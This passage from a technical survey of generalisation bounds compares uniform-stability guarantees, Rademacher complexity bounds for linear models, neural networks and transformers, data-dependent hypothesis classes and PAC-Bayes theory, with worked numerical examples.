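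The caveat concerns uniform stability. Weaker forms fit training-error minimisers very well, as Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio (2005), in *Stability Results in Learning Theory*, show with a short argument. Let f* be the model in the class with the lowest population risk, and f̂ the one with the lowest training error. Then R(f̂) ≥ R(f*) and R_S(f̂) ≤ R_S(f*), and subtracting gives

R(f̂) − R_S(f̂) ≥ R(f*) − R_S(f*)

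The right-hand side is the gap of a model fixed in advance, which is close to zero by Hoeffding's inequality. The gap of a training-error minimiser is therefore almost never very negative. This leaves little to cancel large positive gaps in the average, so if the average gap goes to zero, the gap on nearly every training set does too. By the renaming identity, the average gap equals the average effect of swapping one example. For training-error minimisers, training error therefore converges to population risk if and only if this average effect goes to zero.

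Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2006), in *Learning theory*, showed that a statistical form of leave-one-out stability is sufficient for generalisation in any symmetric algorithm with a bounded loss. For empirical risk minimisation, it is also necessary and sufficient for consistency, meaning that the risk of the returned model converges to the lowest in the class. These results describe what happens as n grows without limit. They don't give a value of β for a bound on 10,000 examples, and β still has to be found for an algorithm without an explicit penalty, such as stochastic gradient descent on a neural network.

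## How tight the step from stability to a guarantee can be

In terms of γ, the effect of replacing one training example, Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem bounds the generalisation gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

γ + (2nγ + L) · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

The stability part of this bound is γ√(n ln(1/δ)) up to constants, whereas the expected gap is at most γ. The extra factor of √n keeps the bound above 2.4 for every n when γ = 1/√n, L = 1 and δ = 0.05.

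Many convex learning problems need stability of this order. A penalty of strength λ makes γ of order 1/(λn), but it also pulls the solution away from the best model, which adds an amount of order λ to the risk. γ and the added risk balance when λ is about 1/√n, which makes γ about 1/√n too. Gradient descent on smooth convex losses has a similar trade-off, because γ grows with the sum of the step sizes, but a smaller sum leaves a higher training error.

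### The first repairs

Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, reduced the bound to order

√( γL ln(1/δ) ) + L · √( ln(1/δ) / n )

For a penalised kernel method, √γ is of order 1/√(λn), the rate that Bousquet and Elisseeff had thought possible. The proof uses a technique from privacy research. Hypothetically, the algorithm is trained on many independent datasets, and a rule that is also stable picks a run with nearly the largest gap. Stability keeps the expected gap of the chosen run small, which limits how often large gaps can occur.

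The same paper bounds the mean square of the gap by 16γ² + 2/n when L = 1. The corresponding term in the 2002 analysis was proportional to γ, which is much larger than γ² when γ is small.

A year later, Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, gave a much simpler proof of the √γ bound. The gap is an average over examples, so it is also the average of the gaps on blocks of m examples. If we hold the examples outside a block fixed, McDiarmid's inequality limits the block's gap to about γ√m + 1/√m (taking L = 1). Choosing m = 1/γ gives a bound of about 2√γ.

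To go further, they cut off the rare values outside a narrow range, so that the next round of the block argument starts from a range smaller than L. About log n rounds give a bound of order

γ ln n · ln(n/δ) + L · √( ln(1/δ) / n )

With stability γ = 1/√n, the newer bound is only logarithmic factors larger than the sampling error of a model fixed in advance. For penalised convex learning, it puts the risk within order ln(n/δ)/√n of the lowest achievable, whereas the 2018 bound gave only order n^(−1/3).

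### A sum of weakly interacting functions

Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, shortened the proof and explained where the 2002 argument loses its factor of √n. For each training example, define

gᵢ(S) = average over z′ of [ R(A(Sⁱ)) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), zᵢ) ]

where, as before, z′ has replaced zᵢ in Sⁱ. The sum of the gᵢ equals n times the gap, with an error of at most 2nγ. Each gᵢ averages to zero over zᵢ when the other examples stay fixed, because the model A(Sⁱ) has never seen zᵢ. Changing any other example moves gᵢ by at most 2γ.

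Since gᵢ depends on n − 1 other examples, it can fluctuate by about γ√n. If all n functions rose and fell together, their average would fluctuate by the same amount, and that is the 2002 bound. But they hardly move together. For two different examples i and j, the zero averages allow us to subtract terms without changing the expectation:

E[gᵢ(S) gⱼ(S)] = E[ (gᵢ(S) − gᵢ(Sʲ)) · (gⱼ(S) − gⱼ(Sⁱ)) ]

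Both factors on the right are at most 2γ in size, so the expectation is at most 4γ². The fluctuations therefore largely cancel in the average, which typically has size of order γ + L/√n.

This settles the question for the mean square, but guarantees about rare events require higher moments. The norm ‖X‖ₚ = (E|X|ᵖ)^(1/p) gives more weight to rare large values as p grows. By Markov's inequality, |X| exceeds e · ‖X‖ₚ with probability at most e⁻ᵖ. With p = ln(1/δ), a bound on ‖X‖ₚ therefore gives a bound on |X|, e times as large, that fails with probability at most δ.

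To bound these moments, Bousquet and colleagues grouped the examples into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and averaged out the other examples in each block one scale at a time. Each scale adds a term of order pnγ to the bound on the sum, and there are about log₂ n scales. After division by n, the gap is of order

γ ln n · ln(1/δ) + L · √( ln(1/δ) / n )

The mean-square bound has no factor of log n, which made them suspect that this one was avoidable too. They left the question open.

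### Removing the last logarithm

In August 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that it is. For a loss between 0 and L and any p ≥ 2,

‖R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))‖ₚ ≤ 33pγ + L · √(2p/n)

The gap is therefore of order γ ln(1/δ) + L√(ln(1/δ)/n).

The proof first subtracts from each gᵢ its average given zᵢ alone. The subtracted parts are independent and bounded, so they contribute only the usual sampling error. The remainder, hᵢ, is doubly centred, meaning it averages to zero over zᵢ with the other examples fixed, and also over the other examples with zᵢ fixed.

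The next step is a special case in which each example is a fair random sign, +1 or −1, so a dataset is a corner of an n-dimensional cube. Let F be the sum of the hᵢ. If the expectation of exp(t|F|) is below a constant for some t of order 1/(nγ), then ‖F‖ₚ is at most of order pnγ. Double centring makes each hᵢ equal to the i-th sign times a mean-zero function of the other signs. Most of the proof then reduces to bounding the expectation of a product of n factors, each close to 1.

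That expectation equals the expected number of fixed points of a random map from the cube to itself. Two different corners are rarely both fixed, because the map's output changes little between nearby corners, so it seldom sends each to itself. The expected number of fixed points is therefore below a constant that does not depend on n. The argument covers all the examples at once, so it involves no sum over scales and no log n.

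The proof extends the result from signs to arbitrary examples by pairing each training example with an independent copy and tossing a coin to choose between them. Once the pairs are fixed, only the coin tosses are random, so the result for the cube applies. The double centring then holds only approximately, but McDiarmid's inequality bounds the error by another term of order pnγ.

*Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026), published in November, gives a second proof with a slightly better constant. The proof also covers vector-valued quantities such as gradients, and allows some training examples to have more influence than others.

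### Lower bounds

*A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) had already shown that both terms are unavoidable at moderate confidence. It constructs a stable algorithm whose gap is at least γ/4 + L/(32√n) with probability at least 3/64. The inputs come in mirror-image pairs, and there are so many pairs that a sample rarely draws from the same one twice. The algorithm shifts its prediction for each input it has seen slightly towards the right answer, which makes the prediction for the mirror image worse by the same amount. This lowers the training error by an amount of order γ without changing the population risk. The L/√n term comes from a chance imbalance between easy and hard examples in the sample.

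A result that holds with constant probability does not show how the gap grows as δ shrinks. Bousquet and colleagues constructed functions that give the right growth, but these functions take values of order nγ. When γ is about 1/√n, such values are far too large to come from a learner with a bounded loss.

*The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) explains why the obvious fix, clipping the predictions to the allowed range, fails. Suppose each example carries a random sign, T is the sum of the signs in the training set, and the learner's prediction has size γT. The generalisation gap is then γT²/n, which reaches order γp with probability about e⁻ᵖ, as required. When it does, T is about √(np), so the prediction has size about γ√(np). This exceeds L once p passes L²/(γ²n), which is also the point at which γp overtakes the sampling term L√(p/n). Clipping therefore removes exactly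 the part of the tail that the construction was meant to produce.

Dewasurendra's learner uses a huge number of independent sign features instead of one. It ignores a feature unless at least about five-eighths of that feature's signs in the training set are positive. Near that threshold, the feature's weight rises by at most γ per replaced example, up to a cap of order γp. The prediction depends on the largest weighted feature values, so its stability does not worsen as the number of features grows. On fresh inputs the features are balanced and their effects cancel, so the population risk is L/2 whatever the training set. When one feature has crossed the threshold in the training set, the learner uses the imbalance to reduce its training error by an amount of order γp.

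For any single feature, such an imbalance has a probability that is exponentially small in n. The construction includes enough features for one of them to cross with probability about e^(−p/2), which leaves room for an unlucky sampling error to occur at the same time. Groups of features with caps that grow by a factor of four cover the different values of p. One learning problem thus has a gap of at least a constant times

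min{ L, γp + L√(p/n) }

with probability at least e⁻ᵖ, for every p from 1 up to a constant fraction of n.

With 4,096 examples, the first group alone needs about 10⁵⁵ features. Dewasurendra shows that a polynomial number cannot suffice for a construction of this form, but does not claim that every possible construction must be so large. This worst case is legitimate because uniform stability places no limit on dimension, but it is weak evidence about the gaps of algorithms that people use. The November paper by Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen has a different construction that works for every n and every p ≥ 1, with up to 2ⁿ possible examples.

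### What the constants do

At δ = 0.05 we can take p = ln 20 ≈ 3.0. With L = 1, the August 2026 moment bound and Markov's inequality then limit the gap to about

269γ + 6.7/√n

while the 2002 theorem gives

(1 + 2.45√n)γ + 1.2/√n

The coefficients of γ in the old and new bounds are equal at n ≈ 12,000, and the old bound is smaller below that. For larger samples, the new bound is smaller only if γ is above roughly 2/n, because its sampling term is more than five times as large as the old bound's. At n = 1,000,000 and γ = 0.001, the old bound's stability term alone is about 2.4, while the whole new bound is about 0.28.

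The table compares the bounds with explicit constants at γ = 1/√n and L = 1. Setting p = ln(1/δ) converts both moment bounds into high-probability bounds.

| Bound on the gap | n = 10⁴, δ = 0.05 | n = 10⁶, δ = 0.05 | n = 10⁸, δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, McDiarmid | 2.47 | 2.45 | 5.26 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, √γ bound | 2.56 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, mean square with Chebyshev | 0.19 | 0.019 | 0.42 |
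| Bousquet and colleagues, with log n | 39 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, without log n | 2.75 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

At 95 per cent confidence, the 2018 mean-square bound combined with Chebyshev's inequality is by far the best. The first column corresponds to the support vector machine of the previous section at λ = 0.01. There the 2002 theorem added a vacuous 2.47 to the training loss, while the mean-square bound adds 0.19. With γ = 1/√n, the 2026 bound is tighter than the mean-square bound only when δ is below about 0.00002, which matters mainly to someone who needs a guarantee covering thousands of trained models at once.

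The upper and lower bounds match in their dependence on γ, L, n and δ, but their constants are still far apart. The stability term is about 90γp in the August upper bound and γp/256 in the November lower bound, so better proofs could still improve the constants considerably.

### Using more than γ and L

A general theorem about stable algorithms that uses only γ and L must give a guarantee with a term of order γ ln(1/δ). Improving the guarantee by more than a constant factor requires further information about the method or the data, such as the curvature of the loss or a measure of stability that depends on the data distribution.

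The sampling term can also shrink when the trained model's loss varies little on fresh data. The November paper by Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen replaces L in that term with the standard deviation of this loss and adds a term of order L ln(1/δ)/n. The variance of a loss between 0 and L is at most R(L − R), where R is the population risk. For a given δ, the guarantee therefore tightens as fast as 1/n whenever R and γ both shrink at that rate.

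Faster rates are also possible for the excess risk, the amount by which a model's population risk exceeds the lowest in its class. A Bernstein condition requires the variance of the difference between the model's loss and the best model's loss to be at most a constant times the excess risk. The sampling noise in this comparison therefore shrinks as the model approaches the best one. In *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021) obtained the first high-probability excess-risk bound of order (ln n)/n that uses both this condition and uniform stability.

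Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen also removed the logarithm for training-error minimisation when the loss has Lipschitz constant G and is λ-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as (λ/2) times the squared distance. This leaves an excess risk of order G² ln(1/δ)/(λn).

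## The case for measuring the class of models: Rademacher complexity

A uniform-stability guarantee needs a value of β or γ for the algorithm, and the proof for support vector machines gives one only for the exact minimiser of a convex, penalised objective. That proof no longer applies if the user stops the solver early, adjusts its settings by hand or has a bug in the code. A Rademacher bound still holds in these cases because it covers every model in a class at once, however the algorithm chose among them. The user doesn't have to retrain the algorithm or work out how its output would change if an example were removed, but does have to measure the complexity of the class. The training sample provides much of the information needed to do so.

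### Correlation with random signs

Let s₁, …, sₙ be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class F of real-valued functions on the sample S is

Rad_S(F) = average over the signs of [ max over f in F of (1/n) · (s₁f(z₁) + … + sₙf(zₙ)) ]

If no function attains the maximum, the definition uses the least upper bound. A class with one function has complexity 0, because the signs average out. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample has complexity 1. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) uses a version with an absolute value around the sum and an extra factor of 2, so constants differ between papers.

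Rademacher complexity depends on the inputs in the sample, whereas the VC dimension depends on the worst possible inputs. Linear classifiers in a thousand dimensions can label some sets of 1,001 points in every possible way. But if all n inputs in the sample lie on one line, the same classifiers can produce at most 2n of the 2ⁿ possible labellings, and the Rademacher complexity is correspondingly small.

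For a classifier with outputs of +1 and −1, the correlation with the random signs is 1 minus twice its error rate when the signs are used as labels. We can therefore estimate the complexity by drawing random labels and finding the classifier in the class that makes the fewest errors on them. Bartlett and Mendelson prove that a single draw of the labels is enough. With 10,000 examples, the estimate from one draw is within 0.027 of the expected complexity at 95 per cent confidence.

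Finding the classifier that best fits random labels is hard for interesting classes, according to Bartlett and Mendelson. A search that misses this classifier underestimates the complexity, and the resulting bound may be false. Most of the research therefore derives upper bounds on the complexity from the structure of the class.

### From random signs to a guarantee

Let ℓ∘F be the class of loss functions z ↦ ℓ(f, z) for f in F, and let Φ(S) be the largest generalisation gap of any model in F. In the lecture notes *Rademacher Complexity*, Sutherland (2024) bounds Φ(S) using three ideas.

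McDiarmid's inequality comes first. Replacing one example changes the training error of every model by at most L/n, so it changes Φ by at most L/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

Φ(S) ≤ E[Φ(S)] + L · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

In the stability proof, the corresponding change was 4β + L/n, because changing the data also changed the trained model. Here the class does not depend on the sample, so the 4β term disappears.

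To bound E[Φ(S)], imagine a second sample S′ of n fresh examples. The population risk of f is its expected average loss on S′. A maximum taken after seeing S′ is on average at least as large as one taken before, so

E[Φ(S)] ≤ E[ max over f of ( R_S′(f) − R_S(f) ) ]

The random signs enter through a symmetry between the two samples. Swapping zᵢ with z′ᵢ leaves their joint distribution unchanged and reverses the sign of the i-th term in the difference. We can therefore multiply each term by a random sign without changing the expectation. Maximising over the two samples separately can only increase the result, and each sample then contributes one Rademacher complexity:

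E[Φ(S)] ≤ 2 · E[Rad_S(ℓ∘F)]

The expected complexity depends on the unknown D. But replacing one example also changes Rad_S(ℓ∘F) by at most L/n, so a second use of McDiarmid's inequality exchanges the expected complexity for the observed one. Splitting δ between the two uses gives the form in the lecture notes of Barik and Chhabra (2025). With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

R(f) ≤ R_S(f) + 2 · Rad_S(ℓ∘F) + 3L · √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

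The result also covers plain training-error minimisation, which is not always uniformly stable, even over a finite class. On average, the minimiser's population risk exceeds the lowest in the class by at most 2 · E[Rad_S(ℓ∘F)].

### Contraction and the linear class

The bound involves the complexity of the losses, while what we usually know about is the models. Talagrand's contraction lemma connects the two. If the loss has Lipschitz constant G as a function of the prediction, then

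Rad_S(ℓ∘F) ≤ G · Rad_S(F)

The proof replaces the loss with the prediction on one example at a time. Averaging over that example's sign leaves a maximum over pairs of models, which depends on the example only through the difference between the models' losses on it. This difference is at most G times the difference between their predictions.

Now take the linear functions f(x) = w · x with ‖w‖ ≤ B, on inputs of length at most κ. For given signs, the best w points along the vector s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ, so the complexity is B/n times the average length of that vector. The average length is at most the square root of the average squared length. When we expand the square, the products of different examples vanish on average because their signs are independent, and ‖x₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ‖² remains. Hence

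Rad_S(F) ≤ (B/n) · √( ‖x₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ‖² ) ≤ Bκ/√n

The number of dimensions does not appear, and the same argument works in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. With the margin loss, whose slope is at most 1/ρ, we get

error rate ≤ (average margin loss on S) + 2Bκ/(ρ√n) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

We can apply this to the support vector machine with 10,000 examples, κ = 1 and ρ = 1. The zero function has a hinge loss of 1, so the solution satisfies λ‖f‖² ≤ 1 and its norm is at most 1/√λ. For λ = 0.01 this gives B = 10, and the bound adds 0.21 to the clipped training loss, whereas the 2002 stability theorem added 2.47. The complexity term is of order 1/√(λn).

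Bousquet and Elisseeff objected that a user learns the solution's norm only after training, but here λ already limits it. When nothing limits the norm in advance, we can apply the bound to the classes with norm at most 2, 4, 8 and so on, and allow the k-th class a failure probability of δ/(k(k+1)), so that the total is δ. The user then uses the bound for the smallest class that contains the trained model. If the model's norm is at least 1, this at most doubles the norm in the bound. For a norm near 1,000, it also raises the last term from 0.012 to 0.020.

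### What happens when norms multiply

A feedforward network with d layers multiplies its input by a weight matrix W₁, applies a fixed nonlinearity (usually the ReLU, max(0, t)) to every coordinate, multiplies by W₂, and so on. The Frobenius norm of a weight matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and its spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector.

The natural proof peels off one layer at a time, as in the linear case. Each step multiplies the bound by the layer's Frobenius norm. It also adds a factor of 2, because what remains after removing a layer is the length of a vector, and bounding a length requires allowing for both signs. Neyshabur and colleagues obtained a bound of this kind in 2015, with a factor of 2ᵈ. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, avoided the exponential factor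 by peeling the layers inside an exponential function and taking the logarithm at the end. This turns 2ᵈ into d · ln 2, and a suitable choice of scale reduces it to a square root:

Rad_S(F) ≤ κ · ( √(2d ln 2) + 1 ) · M₁M₂⋯M_d / √n

where M_j is the largest Frobenius norm allowed in layer j.

The bound still contains the product of the layers' norms. For five layers of norm 10, that product is 100,000. If the inputs have length at most 1 and n = 60,000, the size of the training set in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, dividing the product by √n gives 408. The depth factor is 3.6, so the bound on the complexity is about 1,480. With the older factor of 2⁵, it would have been about 13,000.

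Whether 1,480 is too large depends on the margin ρ, because the complexity term in the guarantee is twice this number divided by ρ. Doubling every weight matrix of a ReLU network without bias terms multiplies both its margins and its norm product by 2ᵈ but changes no prediction. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) stresses that margins are meaningful only after division by the norms. In this example, the margin would have to exceed about 3,000 for the complexity term to fall below 1. At a margin of 10, reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 530 billion examples.

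Golowich and colleagues show that the complexity of such a class can be at least of order κM₁M₂⋯M_d/√n, so removing the product requires describing the networks differently, because a better proof for the same class would still contain it. Frobenius norms are a crude description. A 100 × 100 identity matrix has Frobenius norm 10, so five layers with norms of 10 might pass a non-negative input through unchanged.

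Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, had used spectral norms, which are 1 for the identity. They also compare each layer with a reference matrix V_j that the user fixes before training, such as zero or the identity. For the ReLU, their spectral complexity is

C = ‖W₁‖⋯‖W_d‖ · [ (a₁/‖W₁‖)^(2/3) + … + (a_d/‖W_d‖)^(2/3) ]^(3/2)

where ‖W_j‖ is the spectral norm and a_j adds up the lengths of the rows of W_j − V_j. Up to constants and logarithms, the error rate is at most the fraction of training examples with margin below ρ, plus κC/(ρ√n), plus the usual sampling term. The statement holds for every network and every ρ at once, so the user can insert the norms after training.

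They trained a version of the image classifier AlexNet. The product of spectral norms kept growing during training after the gap between test and training error had levelled off. Dividing by the margins removed this growth. The normalised margins were smaller on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, than on MNIST, and smaller still on CIFAR-100, which sorts the same kind of photograph into 100 categories. They were also small when the labels were random. This is evidence that C tracks the difficulty of a task, but the experiments compare distributions of margins and do not show that the bound is below 1.

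C still depends on depth through its bracket. When the reference matrices are zero, each of the bracket's d terms is at least 1, so the bracket is at least d^(3/2). As Golowich and colleagues point out, the bound becomes trivial once d is of order n^(1/3), even if the norm product is 1. For 60,000 examples that is about 39 layers, ignoring constants. They also proved a bound with no explicit dependence on depth or width, though it shrinks at the slower rate of n^(−1/4), and showed that limiting spectral norms alone cannot make the complexity independent of width. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) proves that limiting the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the spectral norms of the rest is enough to remove the dependence on width. But its analysis builds on a class for which the number of examples needed grows exponentially in (B/ε)²,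 where ε is the desired accuracy.

Rademacher complexity bounds can be informative on small problems. Truong (2022), in *On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning*, reports non-vacuous bounds for convolutional networks that sort MNIST images into a small number of classes.

### Measuring the function instead of the layers

Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, measure the function a network computes by how large a weighted combination of standard building blocks is needed to represent it. For ReLU networks, this norm is at most the path norm, which is the product of the absolute weights along each route from input to output, summed over all routes. Adding identity layers leaves the path norm unchanged, because each input has a single route through them, with weight 1.

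The complexity of all ReLU functions with norm at most P in their space is of order P√((d + ln m)/n), where m is the number of input dimensions. The path norm never exceeds the product of the layers' largest absolute row sums, and for ReLU networks some rescaling of the neurons makes the two equal. The complexity therefore still depends on the product of norms, but only on the smallest value that rescaling can give it.

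Their results also suggest that this remaining product reflects real capacity. For functions of a single variable, the ReLU functions of norm at most 1 at any depth are the same as those a shallow network can represent, up to a fixed factor. Deep networks can produce rapidly oscillating functions with few neurons. Nakhleh and Nowak attribute this to the growth of scale from layer to layer, since repeating the nonlinearity without such growth does not produce high frequencies.

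### Local complexity and faster rates

The complexity of a whole class rarely falls faster than 1/√n, because the class includes poor models that no sensible algorithm would return. *Local Rademacher Complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2005) measures only the part of the class near the best model. The argument needs the Bernstein condition from the previous section, under which a model with low excess risk has losses close to those of the best model. A first bound on the excess risk therefore confines the trained model to a neighbourhood of the best one. This neighbourhood is less complex than the whole class, so it gives a tighter bound, which confines the model to a smaller neighbourhood. Repeating this step leads to a fixed point r*, where a neighbourhood of size r* has complexity r*.

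In a linear class with m dimensions, for example, the complexity of a neighbourhood of size r is about √(rm/n). Setting this equal to r gives r* = m/n. With 20 dimensions and 10,000 examples, r* is 0.002, whereas the complexity of the whole class is about 0.045.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, seek the same gain for transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer's attention heads combine information from all positions of a sequence. Earlier bounds for transformers typically fell as 1/√n. Li and colleagues use offset Rademacher complexity, which subtracts a multiple of f(z)² inside the maximum, so that models far from the best one contribute less. For models that minimise training error, they state an excess risk of order 1/n, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate the class. For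 a single layer, there is a further factor proportional to the number of heads.

When labels are noisy, the 1/n rate still requires some condition on the noise or the loss, although they present it as free of the Bernstein condition and apply it to losses such as the absolute error. Suppose the input never varies and the labels are +1 and −1, with +1 more likely by 1/√n. The best prediction is then the largest output the class allows. But in about one in six large samples, −1 is the more common label, and the minimiser returns the most negative output instead. This mistake raises its risk by order 1/√n, so the average excess risk cannot be of order 1/n.

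### Restricting the class to what training reaches

The usual objection to all these bounds is that the class is fixed in advance, regardless of which models training reaches. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) argues that bounds over the whole parameter space of a deep network are vacuous, while training visits only a thin, data-dependent part of it. A counterexample by Nagarajan and Kolter, which a later section examines, strengthens the objection. The best reply is to make the class smaller, and stability is one way to do that.

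Liu, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Stability and Hypothesis Complexity*, carry this out for linear predictors, including kernel methods. They assume that replacing one example moves the trained weight vector by at most α, which is stronger than requiring the loss to change little. An inequality similar to McDiarmid's then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained vector lies within α√(2n ln(2/δ)) of its own average over all training sets. The class they measure is the ball of this radius around the average. Nobody can compute the centre, because it depends on D, but it doesn't depend on the sample, so the ball counts as fixed in advance. Its complexity depends only on its radius, which takes the place of B in Bκ/√n. The √n in the radius cancels, and with probability at least 1 − 2δ

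R(A(S)) ≤ R_S(A(S)) + 2Gκα · √( 2 ln(2/δ) ) + L · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For the support vector machine, α is κ/(λn). The table shows how much each method adds to the clipped training loss at 95 per cent confidence, again with n = 10,000 and κ = ρ = 1.

| λ | Stability, 2002 theorem | Stability, 2018 mean-square bound | Rademacher, all functions up to the norm limit | Liu and colleagues, ball around the average |
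|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.066 | 0.075 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 2.47 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.073 |

The combination gives the smallest number in every row. It also grows only with √(ln(1/δ)), whereas the lower bounds in the previous section show that uniform stability alone allows gaps of order γ ln(1/δ). The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues also use the fact that predictions are linear in a vector that moves little. Networks lack this linear structure, so the theorem does not cover them.

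Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization*, allow the class to depend on the data. The algorithm first uses the training sample S to choose a class F_S and then picks any model from it. A common example is learning features from the data and then fitting a classifier to the same data. The family of classes is stable at level γ if, after one example in S is replaced, every model in the old class has a counterpart in the new one whose loss differs by at most γ at every point.

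The largest gap within F_S then changes by at most 2γ + 1/n when one example changes (for L = 1), and McDiarmid's inequality gives, for every f in F_S,

R(f) ≤ R_S(f) + 2 · Rad* + (1 + 2nγ) · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Rad* is a version of Rademacher complexity that uses two samples. The random signs decide which sample supplies each example for choosing the class, and the maximum is over the models in the class chosen from that mixture. If the class never changes, γ is 0 and the formula becomes the ordinary Rademacher bound. If each class contains a single model, Foster and colleagues can replace 2 · Rad* with γ, which gives exactly the theorem of Bousquet and Elisseeff.

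Between these extremes, the factor 2nγ means that the bound goes to zero only if γ shrinks faster than 1/√n, as in the 2002 bound. Foster and colleagues also adapt the later stability bounds of Feldman and Vondrák, but those versions include a term for how much the losses of models within one class differ, so they help only when the models in F_S have similar losses.

For networks, the natural choice of F_S is the set of all weights that training passes through. Leroux and colleagues describe 2026 work by Tuci and colleagues that assumes this trajectory is stable, meaning that a model chosen from one trajectory has a close counterpart on the trajectory from a slightly different dataset. The assumption replaces terms for the statistical dependence between the trajectory and the data, which are intractable for practical optimisers. The resulting guarantee covers only algorithms with stable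 trajectories, and it requires a stability constant for network training.

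## The case for a prior over models: PAC-Bayes

A Rademacher bound adds the same amount to the training error of every model in a class. If the class contains complex models, that amount is large even when training returns a simple one. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the added amount depends on the outcome of training, and it is larger the less likely the analyst considered that outcome beforehand.

Let P be the prior, chosen without using the sample, and Q the posterior, which may depend on the sample in any way. R(Q) and R_S(Q) are the population risk and the training error, averaged over models drawn from Q. The KL divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(f)/P(f)) over models f drawn from Q. It is 0 when the distributions are equal, and infinite when Q gives positive probability to a set of models that has probability 0 under P.

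Alquier's tutorial *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) traces the approach to Shawe-Taylor and Williamson's analysis of a Bayesian estimator and to the first PAC-Bayes bounds, by McAllester, in the late 1990s. The posterior Q does not have to come from the prior P by Bayes' rule. The guarantee still holds if the prior is poorly chosen, but it is looser.

### The theorem

For a loss between 0 and 1 and at least eight examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

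R(Q) ≤ R_S(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

This is McAllester's bound with slightly better constants. It follows from a result by Maurer that Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj (2019), in *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality*, count among the tightest known:

kl( R_S(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

Here kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is the KL divergence between two coin flips with probabilities of heads q and p. Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², turns Maurer's form into McAllester's.

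Suppose n = 50,000, the divergence is 5,000 nats and δ = 0.05. The logarithm is then about 9.1, so the gap is at most √(5,009/100,000), or about 0.22. Nearly all of this bound comes from the divergence, and reducing δ to one in a million adds only 11 nats. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. Maurer's form is considerably tighter when the training error is low. For R_S(Q) = 0.03, it bounds the population risk by 0.17, compared with 0.25 from McAllester's form. For R_S(Q) = 0, the bounds are 0.095 and 0.22 respectively.

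### Proof by change of measure

Write E_Q and E_P for averages over models drawn from Q and from P. For any function φ of a model,

E_Q[φ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp φ]

To prove this, reweight P in proportion to exp φ and call the result P_φ. Expanding the definition of the divergence gives

KL(Q‖P_φ) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[φ] + ln E_P[exp φ]

and a KL divergence is never negative. This inequality, due to Donsker and Varadhan, replaces an average over Q, which depends on the sample, with an average over P, which does not.

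Now take φ(f) = n · kl(R_S(f) ‖ R(f)). For a fixed model f, Maurer showed that the expectation of exp φ(f) over samples is at most 2√n. Because P does not depend on the sample, we can average over models and samples in either order, so the expectation of E_P[exp φ] over samples is also at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, E_P[exp φ] is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. On every such sample, the change of measure gives

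n · E_Q[ kl(R_S(f) ‖ R(f)) ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)

for all Q at once. Since kl is convex, the left-hand side is at least n · kl(R_S(Q) ‖ R(Q)), and dividing by n gives Maurer's bound.

If P is uniform over N models and Q puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln N. The theorem then reproduces the bound for a finite class, with a slightly larger logarithm. *Fast-rate PAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds via Shifted Rademacher Processes* (Yang, Sun and Roy, 2019) describes how Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari derived a PAC-Bayes bound from Rademacher complexity. The set of all posteriors within K nats of the prior has Rademacher complexity of order √(K/n). A PAC-Bayes bound is therefore a form of uniform convergence over distributions, with an allowance that grows with the posterior's distance from the prior.

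### Why the prior is fixed and the predictor random

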